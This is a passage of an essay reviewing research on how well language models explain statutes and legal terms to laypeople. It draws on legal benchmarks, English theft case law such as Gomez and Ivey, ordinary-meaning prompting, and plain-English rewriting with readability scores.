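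In this first round, the model's only errors were telling people who qualified that they did not. Simpson and colleagues tried to correct this with a prompt that warned about chains of exceptions and told the model to consider each exemption separately. Wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now also wrongly accepted 20 applicants, including some with 499 flight hours. Its score dropped from 61 to 44. Telling this model to check all the exceptions was clearly not safe, though a better prompt may exist, since they tested only one such prompt in full.

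Most of the failures disappeared when Simpson and colleagues repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompt, test software and model name. Claude Opus 4.6 then got 67 of the 68 scenarios right. GPT-5.4, which had made two errors on the 58 insurance scenarios in March, made none on those or on 16 new ones. Neither developer had announced a new version. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the spacecraft set fell from 62 to 60, a change too small to mean much.

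Simpson and colleagues conclude that the developers changed the models without notice. This is plausible, since a jump from no correct answers in 70 attempts is hard to put down to luck. But it is not certain, because their test software has produced wrong results before. They first reported a score of 27% for GPT-5.3 on a small set of scenarios, then raised it to 64% after finding that the software had cut off some of the model's answers. They also withdrew a finding about GPT-5.4 that they could not reproduce. Either way, a test result for a named model needs a date, and even a recent result may not apply to the chatbot someone uses today.

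By April, the strongest models had mostly stopped making this mistake when the rules were short and complete. Claude Opus 4.7 answered all 68 spacecraft scenarios and all 74 insurance scenarios correctly. Among weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still got eight spacecraft scenarios wrong, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini got nine insurance scenarios wrong.

Simpson and colleagues then wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios, and three of the four model set-ups failed the same one. The claim was for damage done to sound property to reach a defective part. The policy restores cover for such damage on large projects, but only if the claim meets an earlier condition, which this one did not. The three set-ups answered that the damage was covered, which is a more dangerous error than a wrong rejection for a policyholder about to spend money. GPT-5.4 made this mistake on its default setting, without extended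 reasoning, but not on a setting that made it reason first. This is only one scenario, but it is some reason to use a chatbot's slower reasoning mode, if it has one, for legal questions.

The perfect scores of Aethis's system are weak evidence that it is better, because the answer key comes from the same formal rules that the system applies. A fairer comparison uses LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks written by other researchers. One task asks whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. In everyday speech hearsay means rumour, but in US federal courts it means, roughly, a statement made outside the hearing and offered to prove that its content is true. When the prompt described the rule, GPT-5.4 was right in 40 of 47 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 39 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 35. Aethis's system was right in 45, but its developers had seen these cases while refining its rules. On six LegalBench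 tasks that the developers picked at random, the system's lead over the two Claude models was not statistically significant.

### Many provisions at once

Real questions often involve more provisions than these. For *OpenExempt* (January 2026), Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues built 9,765 tasks from US bankruptcy law, which lets people in debt protect some of their property from creditors, such as a car up to a value of $4,450. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5, the facts and the relevant statutes. To make sure that each task had one correct answer, they removed references to outside laws and avoided vague standards such as "reasonably necessary", which made the law in the tasks simpler than the law a real debtor would face.

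Even so, the models' scores fell sharply as the cases became more complex. When GPT-5 had to match each possession to the exemptions that could protect it, its F1 score was 0.92 on the basic cases and 0.55 on the advanced ones. When it had to work out the best overall plan for the debtor, its score fell from 0.93 to 0.40. No model scored above 0.63 on any of the advanced tasks.

Servantez and colleagues then varied one source of difficulty at a time. The exemptions that a debtor may use depend on where they lived before filing for bankruptcy, under a rule that looks back 730 days. Models built for step-by-step reasoning applied this rule almost perfectly to people who had lived in only one home, but their F1 scores fell by at least 0.145 when the number of homes rose from three to four. Adding possessions made little difference to the best models. GPT-5's score on the overall plan fell by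 only 0.034 when a debtor had eight possessions instead of two. Irrelevant facts barely affected the strongest models on the simpler tasks, but they lowered scores on the overall plan. The main difficulty therefore seems to be combining rules and facts, more than reading any one exemption.

These figures probably overstate how often a model would misstate a single exemption, and all 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. But even a simple question like "can I keep my car?" may involve the rules on residence, the value limit, and a choice between state and federal exemptions.

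*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on taxes, housing, immigration and airline baggage fees. It also supplied the rules, and it reported results for questions selected for difficulty. On 78 yes-or-no questions about state housing law, no model scored above 47 out of 100 on the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers. Guessing would score about 50 if the correct answers were evenly split. Scores this low mostly reflect how the questions were selected and do not show how models do on ordinary ones.

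Dou and colleagues asked models to translate the rules and facts into a small computer program, which let the researchers see where the reasoning went wrong. They examined the cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 93% of these failures came from using the wrong provision or misreading its conditions. In the tax calculations, the models more often chose the right rule but recorded the facts wrongly, such as a person's filing status. The housing result resembles Hariri and Ho's finding that, in unemployment insurance, models often failed to cite the correct section even when a search had retrieved it.

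Specialised products do not reliably solve the problem. In November 2026, Virgolin and colleagues reported that only two of five purpose-built assistants consistently did better on their AI Act questions than three general systems, two of which used GPT-5.5. Virgolin and colleagues work for regenold, the consultancy that ran the contest, and only five of the roughly 50 organisations and individuals they contacted took part.

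### Right answers with incomplete reasons

Most of these tests check only whether a model reaches the right decision. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) also checked the model's reasons. It gave six openly available models from the Qwen, gpt-oss and DeepSeek families questions about policies, contracts, administrative rules and basketball transactions, with the relevant rules supplied. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions rested on incomplete or inconsistent reasons. The share ranged from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the worst, and the larger model in each family did better than the smaller one.

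In one of their examples, the model was right to reject a claim. In one version of its reasoning, it overlooked a valid waiver of the deadline and rejected the claim as late. In the other, it recognised the waiver but rejected the claim because the contract did not cover the loss. A test of the decision alone would mark both versions correct, but the first would mislead the claimant about the contract.

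The 40.2% figure is strict because Zhao and colleagues counted reasoning as incomplete if it left out any required condition, even when the remaining steps were enough to justify the decision. For example, someone who fails one element of a test can know they have failed without hearing about the others. The researchers examined the reasoning that the models wrote before deciding, which may be fuller or rougher than the answer a chatbot user sees. Three experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the automatic labels 87% of the time.

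The strict standard is reasonable for explanations of statutes, however, because people use these explanations to decide what to do next. Suppose a 40-year-old wine seller in the invented town asks whether she needs a licence, and a chatbot says yes, because she sells alcohol. The decision is correct, but the reason is wrong, because everyone under 65 needs a licence whatever they sell. If she switches to selling vegetables and lets her licence lapse, she will break the law.

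## Vague words and the case law that fills them in

Anyone who reads the invented licensing rule closely enough can explain it correctly, but explaining section 1 of the Theft Act also requires knowing the court decisions on which the meaning of "appropriates" and "dishonestly" depends.

### "Appropriates" and "dishonestly"

Section 3 does not state whether a person can assume an owner's rights with the owner's agreement, and most people would probably guess that they cannot. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Gomez* (1992), Gomez, the assistant manager of an electrical shop, lied to his manager to persuade him to hand over goods in exchange for two stolen cheques. The House of Lords held by four to one that this was an appropriation, even though the manager had agreed to the sale. The majority followed a 1971 decision in which the court had pointed out that Parliament left the words "without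 the consent of the owner" out of the new Act. Lord Lowry dissented, partly because the dictionary meaning of "appropriate" suggests taking something without authority.

*R v Hinks* (2000) went further, because the prosecution did not have to prove that the defendant had lied. Karen Hinks had befriended a man of limited intelligence, who withdrew about £60,000 from his savings over several months and gave it to her. She argued that a person cannot steal what has become her own property through a valid gift. The House of Lords upheld her conviction by three to two, holding that a person can appropriate a gift even if she becomes its full owner. Lord Steyn, for the majority, thought that the mental elements of theft would protect innocent people well enough.

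An explanation that defines theft as taking something without permission is therefore wrong. These decisions also make the word "dishonestly" more important, because if accepting a gift can be an appropriation, dishonesty is the main difference between stealing and innocently accepting a gift. Section 2 defines dishonesty only in part.

For 35 years the courts filled that gap with a test from *R v Ghosh* (1982). The Court of Appeal told juries to ask first whether the conduct was dishonest by the ordinary standards of reasonable and honest people. If it was, they had to ask whether the defendant must have realised it was dishonest by those standards. A defendant who had not realised this was not guilty.

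The Supreme Court rejected the second question in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017). Phil Ivey, a professional gambler, had won about £7.7 million at a card game after getting the croupier to turn certain cards, which let him recognise them by tiny differences on their backs. The casino refused to pay. The court objected that, under *Ghosh*, the more warped a defendant's standards were, the less likely a conviction became. It held that a court should establish what the person actually knew or believed about the facts, and then ask whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people, whether or not the person agrees with those standards.

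Ivey's case was civil, and he lost because he had cheated, whether or not he had been dishonest. The court's remarks about criminal law were therefore not strictly binding. The Court of Appeal settled the matter in *R v Barton and Booth* (2020), holding that criminal courts must use the *Ivey* test. The wording of the Theft Act did not change.

| Person | Under *Ghosh* | Under *Ivey* |
|---|---|---|
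| A visitor who doesn't pay on a bus because they believe buses are free | Not dishonest | Not dishonest |
| A finder who knows that a phone still belongs to someone traceable, but sincerely thinks nobody would call keeping it dishonest | Not dishonest | Dishonest, if ordinary decent people would call it so |
| A campaigner who takes laboratory animals, knowing that most people would call it dishonest but feeling morally justified | Dishonest | Dishonest, if ordinary decent people would call it so |

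The second row shows the situation in which an outdated explanation would mislead someone. It covers fewer people than it seems to, because section 2 still protects a finder who believes that the law itself lets finders keep things. A model could easily still give the *Ghosh* test, since decades of judgments, student notes and textbooks repeat it.

The word "dishonest" is still imprecise after *Ivey*. Lawyers can look up the test, but in a borderline case they cannot be sure what a jury will think ordinary decent people would say. A good explanation has to include a definite statement of the test and a warning that the outcome of borderline cases is uncertain.

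### What court decisions add to a model's explanation

A model can supply the case law from memory, or software can retrieve it for the model. *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)* (Savelka, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches on 42 phrases from US federal statutes, such as "fermented liquor" and "navigation equipment". GPT-4 explained each phrase in one sentence and in ten, first from the provision alone and then with sentences from court decisions that discussed the phrase. Two legal scholars, both co-authors, compared the two versions of each explanation, 84 pairs in all, without knowing which version used the court decisions.

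The scholars mostly preferred the explanations based on court decisions, and never preferred those written without them for factual accuracy. When they did prefer an explanation written without court decisions, it was most often for its clarity, which is worrying for a layperson who can judge only clarity.

Most of the cases that the unaided model cited existed, but the scholars could not find several. Some of the real cases were irrelevant, and for others the model had invented what the court said. Savelka and colleagues print two unaided explanations of "navigation equipment" that conflict with each other. According to the short one, courts have generally read the term broadly, but according to the long one, they have seldom considered it. Someone who read only the short one would think the law was settled.

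When the prompt included the sentences from court opinions, the scholars found no invented or misreported cases. But GPT-4 relied on state cases to explain federal terms, on a case about the same word in another statute, on a dissenting opinion, and on a very old decision that a later court had overturned. The last fault is the *Ghosh* problem, where an explanation accurately reports a judgment that courts no longer follow.

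The experiment made the model's task easier, because people had already read nearly 27,000 sentences and marked the 1,853 most useful. It also tested explanations meant for lawyers, and only one scholar judged the explanations of each phrase. GPT-4 is now an old model, and today's models probably invent fewer cases. The faults in the aided explanations are likely to persist longer, because they came from the material the model was given.

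### From hundreds of judgments to one explanation

*Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to replace the human readers with a system called ATRIE. The system searches a database of Chinese judgments from 1985 to 2021 for those that cite a given article and use the vague term in the court's reasoning. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, discards the cases that only mention the term, copies out the court's reasons from the rest, and records whether the court applied the term. Courts applied the terms more than ten times as often as they declined to, so the system leaves out many of the cases where the term was applied to balance the two groups. The model then writes an interpretation with an analysis, examples of both kinds, and the factors that a judge may weigh.

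One of the 16 terms was "dwelling", which matters because Chinese law punishes theft from a dwelling more severely. In one case, a man paid for sex at a woman's home and then stole from her. The court held that the place was not a dwelling, because she used it for prostitution and not for family life. Without help, Qwen wrongly classified it as a dwelling on the grounds that it was still a private living space. With ATRIE's interpretation, Qwen gave the same answer as the court, with roughly the same reasoning.

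Luo and colleagues used this kind of question as their main test, reasoning that a better interpretation should help a reader decide new cases. They compared ATRIE's interpretations with those the model wrote from memory and those legal professionals had published. Two legal experts also scored the interpretations out of 10.

| Interpretation given to the model | New cases decided correctly | Experts' mark for accuracy | Experts' mark for readability |
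|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | – | – |
| Written by the model from memory | 72.4% | 7.03 | 7.38 |
| Written by legal professionals | 72.1% | 7.68 | 6.26 |
| Written by ATRIE from judgments | 75.0% | 7.18 | 7.18 |

The gains are small. Courts had applied the term in about two-thirds of the test cases, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored about 67%. ATRIE looks better on a balanced F1 score, which rose from 61 to 71 and can't be raised simply by favouring the more common answer. But Qwen was also used to extract the correct answers from the judgments before being tested on them, though a manual check found those answers highly accurate.

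The experts gave ATRIE's interpretations the highest average mark, 7.21 against 7.02 for the professionals' versions, but that average counts readability as much as accuracy. The professionals' versions scored higher on accuracy alone. The interpretations the model wrote from memory were the easiest to read and the least accurate. With only 16 terms and two experts marking them, these differences could be partly chance, though they fit what the scholars in Savelka's study noticed about clarity.

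In a further test, the example cases in ATRIE's interpretations proved more useful than the general analysis. Removing the examples lowered the F1 score by more than three points, while removing the analysis lowered it by less than half a point. Abstract definitions of a vague word often replace it with other vague words, whereas an example shows whether a court applied the word to a particular set of facts. However, ATRIE can provide examples only where courts have published many decisions, and a recent benefits Act may have none.

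### Asking a model for the ordinary meaning

When neither the statute nor a court has defined a word, judges usually start from its ordinary meaning. The standard example, from the philosopher H.L.A. Hart, is whether a rule that bans vehicles from a park covers a bicycle. Some US lawyers now propose asking a language model for a word's ordinary meaning.

In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams (2024) argue that a single answer about a term's ordinary meaning is nearly worthless, but that many together are informative. If a model answers "yes" 51 times out of 100, the meaning is contested, and if it answers "yes" 99 times, it probably isn't. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of the more accurate GPT-4 because they feared that GPT-4 would suppress plausible minority answers. They asked it about each of 25 objects 100 times per prompt and compared the results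 with a survey of 2,835 people by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia. In the survey, 97% of respondents called a truck a vehicle, compared with 67% for a bicycle, 51% for a wheelchair and 19% for a drone.

Three of their four prompts failed to reproduce the survey's results. When asked the survey's question directly, GPT-3.5 was far more certain than people were, classing 11 objects as vehicles every time. Asking it to define "vehicle" first made it even more certain. Asking it to guess the percentage of people who had said "yes" pushed nearly all the averages towards the middle. The fourth prompt asked it to guess, on a verbal scale from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all", how many people had said "yes". This produced results that were statistically indistinguishable from the survey's.

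This success is weaker than it sounds because the statistical test compares only the overall spread of the two sets of scores, not the scores for each object. Under the successful prompt, the model's average for a drone was about 76%, against 19% in the survey. The survey is also a rough benchmark, since about 7% of respondents denied that a vehicle is a vehicle. Despite the figure of 2,835, apparently only 73 people judged each object, because all the published percentages are multiples of 1/73. The true figure for bicycles could therefore easily be ten points higher or lower.

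Engel and McAdams want lawyers to use only prompts that someone has tested against human answers, and to combine the results with other evidence. Their best argument is that people will ask chatbots anyway, few litigants can afford a survey, and 100 answers to a tested prompt are better than one answer to an untested prompt.

In a 2024 insurance case, US federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". He argued that models can predict ordinary usage because they learn from text ranging from novels to comment threads. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, reply that chatbots also learn from specially written questions and answers and from ratings of their own output, neither of which is everyday language. Models also don't search their training data when asked about a word.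 Their answers may imitate what people on the internet have said about the word, which can differ from how people use it. Tobia, who ran the vehicle survey, is a co-author of the paper.

Waldon and colleagues' strongest objection is that harmless-looking changes to a question can reverse the answer. They put Newsom's trampoline question to Ministral 8B, a small open model, which replied that the installation could count as landscaping. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", it replied that this was not typically landscaping. A judge could choose between these prompts without noticing any bias. They present this only as a demonstration, since they tested one model and ran each prompt once. They also cite Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who put the trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times and never got a plain "no". They got 68 plain yeses, 18 answers that it could be landscaping but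 not in the traditional sense, and 14 that it depended on some condition.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested the objection. Two of them, Waldon and Schneider, also worked on the previous article. They gave 15 models 138 scenarios about whether an insurance policy covered a loss, and phrased each question in nine ways that should not affect the answer. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same answer to all nine phrasings.

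That figure exaggerates the problem for ordinary users because some of the phrasings, such as asking whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered, would confuse people too. But without the four most disruptive phrasings, the answers were still unanimous only 33% of the time. The models also differed greatly. Three of them gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked a plain yes-or-no question, so they were hardly responding to the facts. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 of the 138 scenarios.

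The researchers also had answers from more than 1,300 people, about 30 for each scenario. On the plain yes-or-no question, GPT-4's leaning predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Purushothama and colleagues consider an error rate of one in six too high for a court, even though using the human answers to set the model's threshold made it look more accurate. Their figures probably understate what current models can do, because they deliberately focused on models with little training beyond the basic stages, and even GPT-4 dates from 2023.

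The objectors seem to have the better argument about court use, at least until someone shows that one prompt works for many words. A defender of the method can reply that Engel and McAdams had already found most prompts unreliable and insist on testing them for that reason. But a prompt that works for "vehicle" may fail for "landscaping", and anyone who has survey answers for the disputed word no longer needs the model. Even Waldon and colleagues accept that a judge could use a chatbot to look for overlooked arguments about a word, and a layperson can do the same by asking for the competing readings instead of the answer.

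However, the ordinary meaning of a word is often a poor guide to what the law is. In *Gomez*, Lord Lowry's reading of "appropriate" matched the dictionary, but the majority rejected it. A model that perfectly reported how people use the word would therefore misstate the law of theft.

### When one answer hides a dispute

All of this assumes that the user sees the variation, but a person who asks a chatbot once sees only one answer and can't tell from it whether the next 99 would agree. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a word has several legitimate interpretations and a model simply picks one.

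A model's explanation of an unclear word can mislead the user in two ways. It may give only one of several distinct meanings, or, when the word has a single meaning with blurred edges, it may treat a doubtful case as clearly covered or clearly not. "Dishonestly" mostly carries the second risk, now that the courts have settled the test. An Iowa school district faced the same risk when it used ChatGPT to find library books that depicted "sex acts", which a state law prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case, which a yes or no answer would hide.

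Their closest example to a lay explanation is the US tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant, which does not use a language model. It asks taxpayers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary", and then gives a result. Taxpayers may rely on it and learn only later that courts disagree or that they were never entitled to the deduction. A chatbot could do better by explaining why a case is doubtful, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that developers train models to sound helpful and decisive.

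Lawyers and officials also routinely choose one interpretation, but the paper argues that their decisions usually come with reasons, a named author and a way to appeal, while a chatbot gives the same polished answer to huge numbers of people. The paper also suggests that agreement between models could make the problem worse, because a contested reading would look like the only one. That is another reason not to rely on a second chatbot, besides the shared errors that Manrique and colleagues found. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how often chatbots hide a dispute or how many users this harms. It accepts that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful.

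An experiment with judges suggests how much a confident answer can leave out. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger had suffered $750,000 in pain and other non-financial harm in a car accident, and the judge had to choose between the law of Kansas, which capped such damages at $250,000, and the law of Nebraska, which had no cap. Some versions of the case had a firm rule requiring the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had a vaguer standard requiring the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both people lived.

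GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made the legally correct choice every time, while the judges made it 52% of the time, slightly more often than chance. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. The only models that did worse than the judges were some older ones without step-by-step reasoning, and the difference was small. These results suggest that the newest models are very good at applying both rules and standards when given the relevant law.

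But "correct" here means the answer the designers had in mind. Posner and Saran point out that a standard gives judges discretion, so some of the judges who departed from that answer may have been using their discretion properly. Even if all of them were wrong, GPT-5's answer would have been a poor forecast for a litigant who appeared before one of them, though it stated the doctrine excellently. A layperson is likely to take "the court will apply Nebraska law" as a forecast.

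### A fair explanation of a disputed word

An explanation should say "it depends" only where a court could really go either way. It is settled that a valid gift can be an appropriation, even though two of the five judges in *Hinks* would have allowed her appeal and academics have criticised the decision ever since. Hearing about that disagreement wouldn't help a finder or a shopper, who might wrongly conclude that the point is still open. The word "dishonestly" does leave room for doubt, and a fair explanation of it might read as follows.

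> In England and Wales, the Theft Act does not fully define "dishonestly". You are not dishonest if you really believed that you had a legal right to the thing, that the owner would have agreed, or that nobody could find the owner by taking reasonable steps. (The last of these does not protect trustees, or people dealing with a dead person's estate, for property they hold in that role.) Otherwise, the court works out what you actually knew and believed, then asks whether ordinary decent people would call what you did dishonest. It makes no difference whether you thought it was dishonest. Older books and websites may give a different test, because the courts changed it in 2017 and confirmed the change for criminal cases in 2020. Selling a phone you found while ignoring the owner's calls would almost certainly be dishonest, but drinking a colleague's milk because you thought they would be happy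 to share it would not be. If you took £20 from the till at work, against the rules, but meant to replace it the next day, a jury could decide either way. It might matter whether you left a note and whether your manager had let people do this before.

"Dishonestly means knowing that what you are doing is wrong" is much shorter and easier to remember than an accurate explanation. But under that definition, someone who found a phone and kept it, even though its owner could be traced, would be acquitted if they saw nothing wrong in keeping it. Under current law, a jury could convict them.

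## Rewriting a provision in plain English

A model that has the right provision, its exceptions and the case law must still explain them in words a layperson can follow. It replaces technical words, splits long sentences, deletes material, changes the order and adds examples. Each of these edits can make the provision easier to read without changing its legal meaning, but each can also change that meaning while the text still reads fluently.

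### Five changes to the wording

Many technical words have an exact everyday equivalent. Section 1(2) of the Theft Act makes it "immaterial" whether a thief acts for gain, and "it does not matter" is just as accurate. Other words have apparent synonyms that change the legal meaning. Most people use "automobile" and "vehicle" interchangeably, but *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) points out that in Quebec's road law an automobile moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle may also move by human force. Replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" would therefore extend a rule to bicycles.

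Small words can matter just as much. Under section 2(2) of the Theft Act, taking property "may be dishonest" even if the taker is willing to pay. If a model changes "may" to "must", a customer who takes a newspaper from an unattended stall and leaves the price on the counter is automatically dishonest, whereas the Act leaves that question open. Where "may" gives an official a power, the same change turns it into a duty. If a council "may" waive a fee, for example, an applicant who reads "must" might count on a waiver that the council can refuse.

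Splitting sentences removes one of the main obstacles to understanding legal writing. MIT News describes an analysis that found legal documents often have long definitions in the middle of sentences, a structure linguists already knew was hard to understand. *What did I sign?* reports an experiment in which legal wording made a contract harder to remember and understand than plain English did. These embedded clauses hindered recall more than some other features of the legal wording.

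Section 1 can safely be split into "Theft has five elements. The prosecution must prove all of them." It is unsafe to write "You commit theft if you dishonestly take over someone else's property. You also commit theft if you mean them to lose it for good", because "also" changes "and" to "or", making either condition enough for guilt. Under that version, someone who planned to steal a bicycle and then decided against it would be guilty.

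A model can safely delete the closing words of section 1(1), which only give "thief" and "steal" matching meanings, but deleting "by taking reasonable steps" from section 2 would change who is protected. Without those words, the section would protect only a finder who believes that nobody could trace the owner at all. A finder who thought that a private detective might trace the owner would lose the protection.

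Changing the order of a provision can help, for instance by putting the beliefs listed in section 2 directly after the word "dishonestly", but it may also attach a qualification to the wrong thing. In section 2, the restriction on trustees applies only to the belief that the owner can't be traced. If a model wrote "Unless you are a trustee, you are not dishonest if you believe..." and then listed all three beliefs, it would wrongly imply that the other two don't protect trustees.

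Laypeople usually find examples the most useful part of an explanation. A safe example stays within the rule, like the umbrella taken by mistake and then knowingly kept. The words "such as" often introduce errors. Under section 4(2), nobody can steal land except in three listed cases, which mostly concern trustees, people who remove something from the land, and tenants who take fixtures. "You can't steal land except in special cases, such as when a trustee sells it dishonestly" wrongly implies that the list is open-ended. A homeowner whose neighbour has moved the fence by a metre might then report a theft, although the neighbour has not stolen the strip of land.

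*Towards Clear, Simple, and Inclusive Legal Language* (Zimina-Poirot, Gledhill and Bouyé, 2025) compares how ChatGPT and the charity Citizens Advice rewrote a provision of the Equality Act 2010. The provision allows people to treat others differently because of age if this is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Citizens Advice changed the test to "a good enough reason" and added the example of a doctor's surgery that gives free flu jabs only to people over 65, because they are more likely to become seriously ill. ChatGPT gave no example and wrote that the person must prove they had a good reason and acted fairly and reasonably.

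Zimina-Poirot and colleagues prefer the charity's version as more practical for lay readers. It probably is, but ChatGPT's version is closer to the law because it keeps both halves of the test and makes clear who has to prove them. Neither version is exact, because saving money can be a good reason for an employer to act, but British courts do not accept it as a legitimate aim on its own.

### How often models change the law

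*From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026) counted such errors in explanations of 60 articles from Vietnam's Penal Code, Civil Code and Land Law, chosen for their complexity. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-1, all since replaced, explained each article twice in simple terms and gave a practical example. Law students found 594 errors in the 480 explanations. The most common error, with 110 cases, was an example with the wrong legal conclusion. Another 57 examples did not match the provision, so faulty examples accounted for 28% of the errors. The students also found 98 misinterpreted terms, 85 missing exceptions and 80 missing core elements.

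The overall marks did not reflect much of this. Claude 3 Opus made the most errors, 196 in 120 explanations, yet the students who recorded these errors gave it the highest mark for accuracy, 4.71 out of 5. A group of 253 laypeople, who each rated 10 to 15 explanations, gave it 4.78 for readability. Some of the error counts are also hard to believe. The students recorded no failures to take account of another article, although the provisions were complicated. They may have compared the explanations only with the article the model was given.

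Even people with legal training find it hard to judge whether a rewrite has changed a provision's legal meaning. Beauchemin and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 clauses from Quebec insurance forms, and asked five law students to mark from 1 to 10 how well each version preserved the legal meaning. Pairs of students gave the same mark only 26% of the time. Baral (2026) reanalysed the marks in *LexFlip* and found that three students averaged 7.61 and the other two 4.34. For 63% of the clauses, the highest and lowest marks were at least six points apart. The students' task was harder because they saw each clause without the rest of the contract, but one law student's approval is still weak evidence that a rewrite preserves the legal meaning.

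The more a rewrite differed in length from the original clause, the lower its mark tended to be, with a correlation of about 0.64. None of the automatic measures of similarity in meaning that Baral tested predicted the marks as well. This is partly because students took off a point for each error, and the most frequent error was an omission. Even so, a very short version of a long provision is a reason to check for omissions.

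Automatic checks are especially poor at detecting small changes in wording. Baral made 373 edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, such as changing "must" to "may", "and" to "or" or "before" to "after", or multiplying an amount by ten. The edits lowered scores on seven standard measures of similarity by only 2% to 4% of the gap between the score for an identical sentence and the score for an unrelated one.

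A DeepSeek model acting as a judge did better, but still gave the altered sentences an average of 6.69 out of 10. It gave 4.72 when "must" had become "may" and 8.02 when "may" had become "must", which is a light penalty for inventing a legal duty. With a simpler instruction, the judge penalized the edits much more heavily, so the marking scheme was partly to blame. Baral also assumed, without having lawyers confirm it, that every edit changed the legal meaning, though that assumption seems safe for most of these edits.

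This weakness affects how researchers measure progress. *Decode the Law* (Rabbani, Roy and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 pairs of original and simplified legal passages and found that models with extra training on such pairs simplified better than models that saw examples only in the prompt. The paper's measures included BERTScore, one of the scores that barely changed in Baral's French-language test. A higher BERTScore alone would not show that a simplified passage had kept the original's "may", though the paper also used a score for detecting hallucinations.

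### Theft in eleven words

Suppose a chatbot rewrites section 1 of the Theft Act as "taking something without permission and not planning to give it back". Nearly every part of this version makes the offence narrower or wider, although most people would recognise the description as theft and it gives the right answer for an ordinary shoplifter.

| Rewrite | Section 1 | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
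| "taking" | "appropriates" | Narrower | Leaves out someone who dishonestly keeps wages that an employer paid into their account by mistake |
| "something" | "property belonging to another" | Wider | Includes a chair that its owner has abandoned |
| "without permission" | No equivalent | Narrower | Leaves out someone who gets the owner's agreement by lying, as in *Gomez* |
| No equivalent | "dishonestly" | Wider | Includes someone who drinks a colleague's milk, sure that the colleague would not mind |
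| "not planning to give it back" | "intention of permanently depriving" | Both | Includes someone who rides off on a bicycle and leaves it where the owner will find it, but leaves out the borrower who returns an expired season ticket |

Some of the errors would make a reader too cautious and others not cautious enough, so more caution overall would not correct for them. Someone who relied on this version might worry about the milk needlessly and spend the wages when they shouldn't.

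A closer version would be "You steal if you dishonestly treat something that belongs to someone else as your own, and you mean them to lose it for good." This restores the requirements of dishonesty and ownership, and no longer requires the owner's refusal or a physical taking. It still needs a separate explanation of "dishonestly" and a warning about cases like the season ticket.

Plain wording therefore does not have to distort the law. In an abstract reposted by The Living Library, researchers conclude that lawmakers can simplify laws without losing any of their content. MIT News reports that lawyers rated plain-English versions of legal documents as just as enforceable as the originals. Neither finding shows that a chatbot will produce such a version when a layperson asks for one.

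### What a readability score measures

Developers and researchers often use a formula to check whether a text is easy to read. The best known is the Flesch reading-ease score:

Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher score means an easier text. Short sentences and short words raise it, and nothing else affects it. Some US states require insurance policies to meet a set reading level, and Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2024), in *Translating Legalese*, note that Flesch scores have served to check compliance. They describe a score of 65 as plain English that readers aged 13 to 15 can easily understand. (They print the first number in the formula as 206.185, apparently by mistake, which would lower every score by 0.65.)

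Adding "Theft is" to the front of the eleven-word rewrite makes it a sentence of 13 words and 19 syllables. Its score is 206.835 − 1.015 × 13 − 84.6 × (19 ÷ 13), or 70.0.

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The definition in section 1(1), without its closing words on "thief" and "steal" | 24 | 46 | 20.3 |
| "Theft is taking something without permission and not planning to give it back." | 13 | 19 | 70.0 |
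| "Theft is taking something without permission or not planning to give it back." | 13 | 19 | 70.0 |
| "You steal if you dishonestly treat something that belongs to someone else as your own, and you mean them to lose it for good." | 24 | 30 | 76.7 |

The version with "or" would be absurd as law, because anyone who borrowed a pen without asking, or accepted a birthday present intending to keep it, would be a thief. It gets the same score as the version with "and" because both words have one syllable.

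The closer version is as long as the statutory definition, but it has the highest score because its words are so short. A model can score well without sacrificing accuracy, but a high score is not evidence that the rewrite is accurate. Ash and colleagues say the same of their own scores, which is why they also tested readers.

### Whether readers understand more

The largest experiment on readers comes from Google. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read short texts in the original, in a version simplified by Gemini 1.5 Flash, or in both. Only some could look at the text while answering questions. The 31 texts covered six subjects, but each person read texts from only one, in which they had no educational background. Each text had two multiple-choice questions with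 five options each.

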